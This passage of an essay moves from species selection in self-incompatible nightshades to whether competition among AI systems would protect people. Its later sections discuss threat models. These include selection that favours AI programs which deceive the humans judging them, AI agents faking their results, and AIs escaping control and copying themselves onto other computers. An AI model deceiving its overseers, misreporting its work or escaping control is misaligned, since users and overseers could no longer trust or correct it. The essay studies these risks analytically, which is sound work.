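If this condition holds, the share settles where the bracket equals zero, at

*p* = 1 − *q*/(r_I − r_C).

Suppose, with invented rates per million years, that self-incompatible species split at 0.50 and die out at 0.20, so r_I is 0.30. Self-compatible species split at 0.80 and die out at 0.75, so r_C is 0.05. If *q* is 0.15, the condition holds, because r_I (0.30) is more than r_C + *q* (0.20), and the stable share is 1 − 0.15/0.25, or 40%. In a family of 1,000 species, the 400 self-incompatible ones gain a net 120 species per million years through splitting and extinction and lose 60 to self-compatibility. The 600 self-compatible ones gain a net 30 through splitting and extinction, plus the 60 that switched. Both types grow by 15%, so their shares hold steady. If *q* rose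 to 0.25, self-incompatibility would disappear in the long run.

Self-compatible species in this example still increase slightly in number on their own. Species selection can therefore maintain self-incompatibility even if selfing is not the "dead end" botanists have often called it. *Is self‐fertilization an evolutionary dead end?* (2013) points out that the phrase combines two claims, that selfing is irreversible and that selfing lineages go extinct faster than they form new species, and that both were in doubt. Selfing may be irreversible in nightshades without being irreversible in plants generally. *Origin, loss, and regain of self-incompatibility in angiosperms* describes repeated losses and regains across the flowering plants. Where regains are common, species selection is less needed to explain why self-incompatibility persists.

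### How well the nightshade result has held up

The type of model Goldberg's team used is prone to false positives. If one branch of a family flourished because it reached a new continent, and most of its species happened to share some trait, the model can link that trait to the branch's success even though geography was responsible.

Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues tested for this with 651 nightshade species and 29 models in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification* (2019). Some models included an unobserved factor that could also affect splitting and extinction. Others included the number of chromosome sets, because doubling the chromosomes disables self-incompatibility in this family. Breeding system together with an unobserved factor explained the pattern best, and the number of chromosome sets mattered less.

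The team compared models by the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, and counted values above 10 as strong evidence. Adding the unobserved factor to the 2010 type of model improved it by about 61. A model with both influences also beat the unobserved factor alone by about 20, but this result depended on letting the unobserved factor change more easily in one direction than in the other. When both directions were equally easy, the unobserved factor alone did slightly better.

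Self-compatible species with a favourable value of the unobserved factor also diversified faster than self-incompatible species without it. The factor could be geography, since a mostly self-compatible group in Australasia has diversified rapidly, but Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues warn that it may reflect many things, including flaws in the method.

Studies of other plants mostly agree with Goldberg's result. Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues found in 2014 that self-incompatible primroses diversify faster than self-compatible ones. William Freyman and Sebastian Höhna reported in 2019 that evening primrose lineages that lose self-incompatibility split into new species faster for a while and then decline, as one would expect if selfing helps a lineage at first and harms it later.

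All these studies infer extinctions mainly from species that are still alive. *Bee flowers drive macroevolutionary diversification in long-horned bees* calls extinction rates "notoriously difficult to estimate", and Dragomir (2022), in *Parameter Identifiability of a Multitype Pure-Birth Model of Speciation*, notes that biologists adopted such models before anyone had formally shown that the data could determine their parameters. According to *Mating system and speciation I*, researchers have also paid less attention to how selfing affects the formation of new species. The overall advantage of self-incompatible nightshades is therefore better supported than the more specific claim that self-compatible ones both form new species and die out faster. Species selection probably helps to preserve self-incompatibility, but its strength is uncertain.

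### Whether the nightshades refute Yudkowsky

Within weeks of Goldberg's paper, a LessWrong contributor presented it as the clearest demonstration of group selection so far, and as a refutation of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it showed "a sort of species selection", which works because species can't interbreed, so genes for self-compatibility can't spread from one species to another. He concluded that group selection fails because such genes can spread between groups of the same species.

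Critics objected that species do sometimes interbreed, as coyotes and wolves do. This weakens the barrier between species, but a species still exchanges far fewer genes with its relatives than neighbouring groups exchange with each other. Another commenter asked how self-incompatibility could have become common if selfing is always an advantage. But selfing is a disadvantage when inbred seeds do less than half as well as outcrossed ones. A plant then gains by rejecting its own pollen, so selection among individuals could have produced the mechanism.

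Much of the remaining dispute was about words. Some biologists count species selection as a form of group selection, while others keep the two apart because migration undermines group selection but not species selection. Yudkowsky's reply is right about that difference, but his statement that group selection "can't exist" is stronger than his 2007 comments and doesn't fit his example of viruses.

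The nightshades also support his original argument. In each of the 60 or more losses, selection within a species apparently favoured a trait that helped individuals, even though it may have made the species more likely to die out. Selection among species didn't stop any of these losses and only affected how many descendants each species left afterwards.

Species selection is also unlikely to build complex adaptations. These need cumulative selection, meaning selection repeated over many generations of faithful copying, so that each improvement can build on earlier ones. The nightshade family is about 49 million years old. In that time, an annual plant could have passed through tens of millions of generations, whereas a line of species may have split only a few dozen times. Species selection can make an existing trait more common, but it has had few opportunities to assemble a new one that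 protects species from their own genes.

Species selection also affects which species are left for biologists to study. Suppose self-destructive and durable species arise equally often, but self-destructive ones last 100,000 years on average and durable ones five million. At any moment only about 2% of living species will be self-destructive, although half of all species that ever arose were. The survival of most species we see is therefore weak evidence that evolving to extinction is rare, and it does not protect a species in which a harmful gene has just begun to spread.

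## Whether competition among AI systems would protect people

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky turns to humans and describes the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help someone in trouble when others are present. By his account, a single bystander helped a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure 85% of the time, while five bystanders helped 31% of the time. He speculates that selection in hunter-gatherer tribes may have favoured whoever was last to step forward. He writes that humanity now faces several threats to its existence and hardly anyone is stepping forward, and that if it dies out for that reason, it will have evolved to extinction.

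The figures match an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, and Yudkowsky seems to have misread it. Each participant sat alone and heard the seizure over an intercom. Before the voice cut out, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The 31% is therefore one person's chance of acting, not the group's. If five people each acted independently with that probability, at least one would help 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the time, and the victim would be hardly worse off than with a single bystander. The experiment still shows that people leave a shared danger to others, but Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is a guess, as he says himself.

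The post never mentions AI. The idea that machines might evolve past humans dates back to at least 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler published a version of it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that competition among future minds could eliminate everything people value. *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI. Both Bostrom and Hendrycks were arguing against a widespread hope that competition will turn out well.

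### Why competition might help

The simplest hope is that people will choose AIs that serve them. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos put this in evolutionary terms in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*: "A learned system that didn't do what we want would be severely unfit". The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who quote him in *The Selfish Machine*, give aviation as an example. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety more than almost anything else. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company.

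Competing AIs might also restrain one another. The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed in *Wired* in 2023 that AIs should have separate identities and compete to expose each other's misconduct. A leading AI may be stronger than any one rival but weaker than several together, so its rivals have a reason to combine against it. If there are many AIs of similar strength and one turns out badly, the others can help contain it, and its developers can learn from the failure before they build the next.

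Competition among AI systems would protect people only if attack were no easier than defence, since otherwise a single bad system could do enormous damage before the others stopped it. Some of the systems would also have to care about people or need them. In the eighteenth century, the balance of power in Europe kept any one state from dominating the rest, but it didn't save Poland, which three of the powers divided among themselves.

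Some people would accept humanity losing to AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it. Bostrom considers a cruder version of this view, in which the winners deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. He thinks few people would defend it openly, and he replies that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make the outcome good.

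### What competition could eliminate

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads (human minds running on computers) save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to write for them, and eventually to make their decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In his second scenario, the workers are conscious, but friendship, play and art disappear because constant drudgery is more productive.

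Bostrom argues that people can afford pastimes now partly because they have fewer children than they could support and because human children take years to grow up. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Software minds could copy themselves in moments. If their number doubled every week while the economy doubled every four weeks, after four weeks there would be 16 times as many minds but only twice as much income, so the average income would fall to an eighth of its starting level. Minds that kept their pastimes might survive, but as a shrinking fraction of the population with a shrinking share of its wealth.

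Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things people value, but he doesn't predict whether it will. Past progress is weak evidence of future progress, because observers can exist only on planets where evolution happened to produce them.

Hendrycks argues that AI models meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from each other, some spread more widely than others, and new models keep features of old ones. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective AIs, for fear of losing to rivals, and he expects those AIs to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Animals often help their relatives, or others who can return the favour, but he doubts that either motive would lead a far more capable AI to help humans.

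### Domestication or wild selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development roughly meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny it follows that AIs will be selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions because they vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet breeders have made most dogs friendly by getting rid of those that attack people. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because no one chooses which ones reproduce, but when people do choose, the result depends on what they want.

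By this standard, AI models are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even hostile governments have no use for an AI that might turn on its makers. But a domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

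Boudry and Friederich also concede that engineers understand AI models far less well than they understand aircraft. They compare AI engineers to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power could evolve into something very dangerous. And they set aside a separate argument, which has nothing to do with evolution and would remain even if their reply to Hendrycks succeeds. The argument is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal.

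The weakest point in the domestication reply is that breeders can select only what they can observe. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), made this precise with a model in which AIs design their own successors but humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Let *y*ₘ be the amount of program *m* in one generation, *f*ₘ the computing power that people give its descendants, and *Q*ₙₘ the probability that *m* designs program *n* as its successor. The amount of *n* in the next generation is then

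Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ.

Humans control *f* but not *Q*. Fitness here means the computing power a program earns. It need not rise over time, because an AI can design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a copy that only ever copies itself.

He then divides fitness into two parts that add together, one earned by being useful and the other by deceiving the people who judge usefulness. Total fitness is highest when both parts are at their highest. Suppose the most useful program earns 10 units of computing power honestly and the best deception adds 3, so an equally useful deceiver earns 13. After ten generations of faithful copying, the ratio of honest programs to deceivers has fallen to about 7% of what it was.

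Harris's model is a partial answer to the domestication reply, because humans do all the selecting in it and still end up with deceptive AIs. Boudry and Friederich object to stories about scheming AIs on the grounds that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. That objection does not apply to Harris's programs, which need no motives, because deception in the model is whatever wins approval without being useful. However, Harris assumes that the judges never get better at catching it. If they did, and cut off the deceivers' computing power, honest programs would win. Boudry and Friederich expect designers to do this, and they see no convincing reason why deception should build up over many generations without anyone noticing.

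Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs based on their performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for winning over human judges, but only if programs couldn't cheat on the tasks.

### How much selection AI models undergo

Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that competition would shape AIs as thoroughly as it shapes animals. Perry Metzger had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky responds by asking how much pressure there is. Companies compete and go bankrupt, but a spin-off may barely resemble its parent, since the chief executive can't be copied into it. If the resemblance fades after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can accumulate.

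Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, so those that survive tend to be more competent. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where long-lived stars are easier to find than ones that exploded soon after forming. Long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, so stars don't evolve complicated machinery for burning longer.

He lists the conditions under which selection can build complex adaptations. AI models meet some of them:

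| Condition | AI models |
|---|---|
| Entities that replicate | Met. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them exactly. |
| Substantial variation in characteristics | Met between different models, but not between copies of the same one. |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Met. Companies run some models in huge numbers and withdraw others. |
| Lasting correlation between characteristics and reproduction | Doubtful. Developers and customers keep changing what they want. |
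| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Doubtful. Copies are exact, but developers redesign each successor and borrow ideas from competitors. |
| Frequent births that replace much of the population | Met. New models often displace old ones within a year or two. |
| Many repetitions | Not met. OpenAI's GPT series began in 2018 and has had only a handful of numbered generations. |

Exact copying doesn't help selection much here, because selection acts on differences and identical copies have none. The important differences appear when developers train a new model, and they are large and deliberate rather than small and random. Yudkowsky measures the contribution of selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. Picking the best of eight models supplies three bits, so ten rounds supply 30. He estimates that people put thousands of bits of design into a company,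 while selection by bankruptcy adds only a handful.

If that is also true of AI, market competition is unlikely to gradually produce an elaborate drive for power. Such a drive would have to come from design or training, or from AIs that copied and modified themselves quickly enough to meet the missing conditions.

A commenter on the post objected that a disaster may not require any new complex structure. For example, if a separate circuit switches off self-replicating machines, one mutation could disable it. If the machines copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, as in Yudkowsky's example, a single mutant would have a trillion descendants in about 11 hours, provided it didn't run out of material. The commenter also mentioned a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which space colonists who burn up resources to travel faster come to dominate the frontier, even if they start out very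 rare.

The objection is sound, and Yudkowsky's own post supports it. He feared most that such machines might consume the whole Earth without evolving at all. Hamilton's son-making chromosome doesn't require complex adaptation either, since a single mutation is enough to start the collapse. If one AI model in a thousand could copy itself onto other people's computers and the rest couldn't, about ten bits of selection would make that kind the most common. AI systems may therefore be unsafe even when the conditions for complex adaptation aren't met.

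### Whether harming people costs an AI customers

Market selection protects people only if harming them makes an AI less popular. A harm that everyone shares equally doesn't stop an AI from spreading, just as a shared benefit doesn't help the Frodo gene spread.

Suppose a reckless AI earns its customers 20% more than a careful one, and each reckless AI does a little damage to the whole economy. If the total damage cuts everyone's income by a fraction *h*, customers of careful AIs earn 1 − *h* and customers of reckless ones earn 1.2(1 − *h*). The ratio stays at 1.2 however large the damage becomes. If AIs spread in proportion to what they earn, the reckless kind grows from 1% of the market to half in about 25 rounds, while everyone becomes poorer. Reckless AIs lose market share only if they cost their own customers more than a sixth of their income through harm that customers of careful AIs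 escape.

Aviation fits the favourable case, because the people who die in an airline's crashes are usually its passengers. Boudry and Friederich's other example, nuclear power, doesn't fit as well, because a reactor accident harms people nearby whether or not they buy its electricity. Nuclear power still became very safe, but Boudry himself gives much of the credit to public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. This is evidence that politics can make a dangerous industry safer, but it doesn't show that the market would have done so on its own.

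Companies respond to harms that their customers can see. Boudry points out that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its maker rushes to stop the behaviour.

Cheating by an AI agent can be hard to notice. A customer who discovers that an agent faked its results may switch to another, but one who never finds out may be pleased with how quickly the work got done. Public comparisons of how often AIs cheat would make customers more likely to discover cheating and switch, but would be less useful against harms to people other than the customer.

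### Who could police the competitors

Bodies restrain their cells because selection among countless bodies favoured those that did. Human civilisation does not have countless rivals that could replace it if it failed, so any policing of AI will depend on foresight.

Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, could control this selection. A country that taxed the most ruthless AIs, or subsidised minds that still enjoyed life, would lose some productivity. Countries without such policies would outgrow it, and selection would resume among countries. A singleton has no competitors, so it could adopt these policies without being outgrown. He prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because many unconscious or single-minded systems would be useful and harmless.

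Bostrom's singleton could be a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. This breadth makes his conclusion less drastic but also less informative. If a safety rule puts little burden on those who follow it, a more limited agreement might be enough, as it has been for air travel. But AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it can do harm in many more ways. A single authority would also be dangerous if its aims were bad, since no rival would be left to resist it.

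Bostrom allows that competition could end well without a singleton at the start. In a war among advanced minds, the less efficient ones who still valued friendship and play might join the winning side in return for permanent protection. This would require promises that nobody could later break, and the victorious alliance would itself be a singleton. He considers this a wasteful and risky way to create a singleton that people could set up directly.

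Evolutionary biology shows that an outcome isn't necessarily good for people just because it came from competition. A mutant Y chromosome can outcompete the normal one in every generation until no females are left. But biology doesn't show that competition among AIs must end badly, since selection by people turned wolves into sheepdogs.
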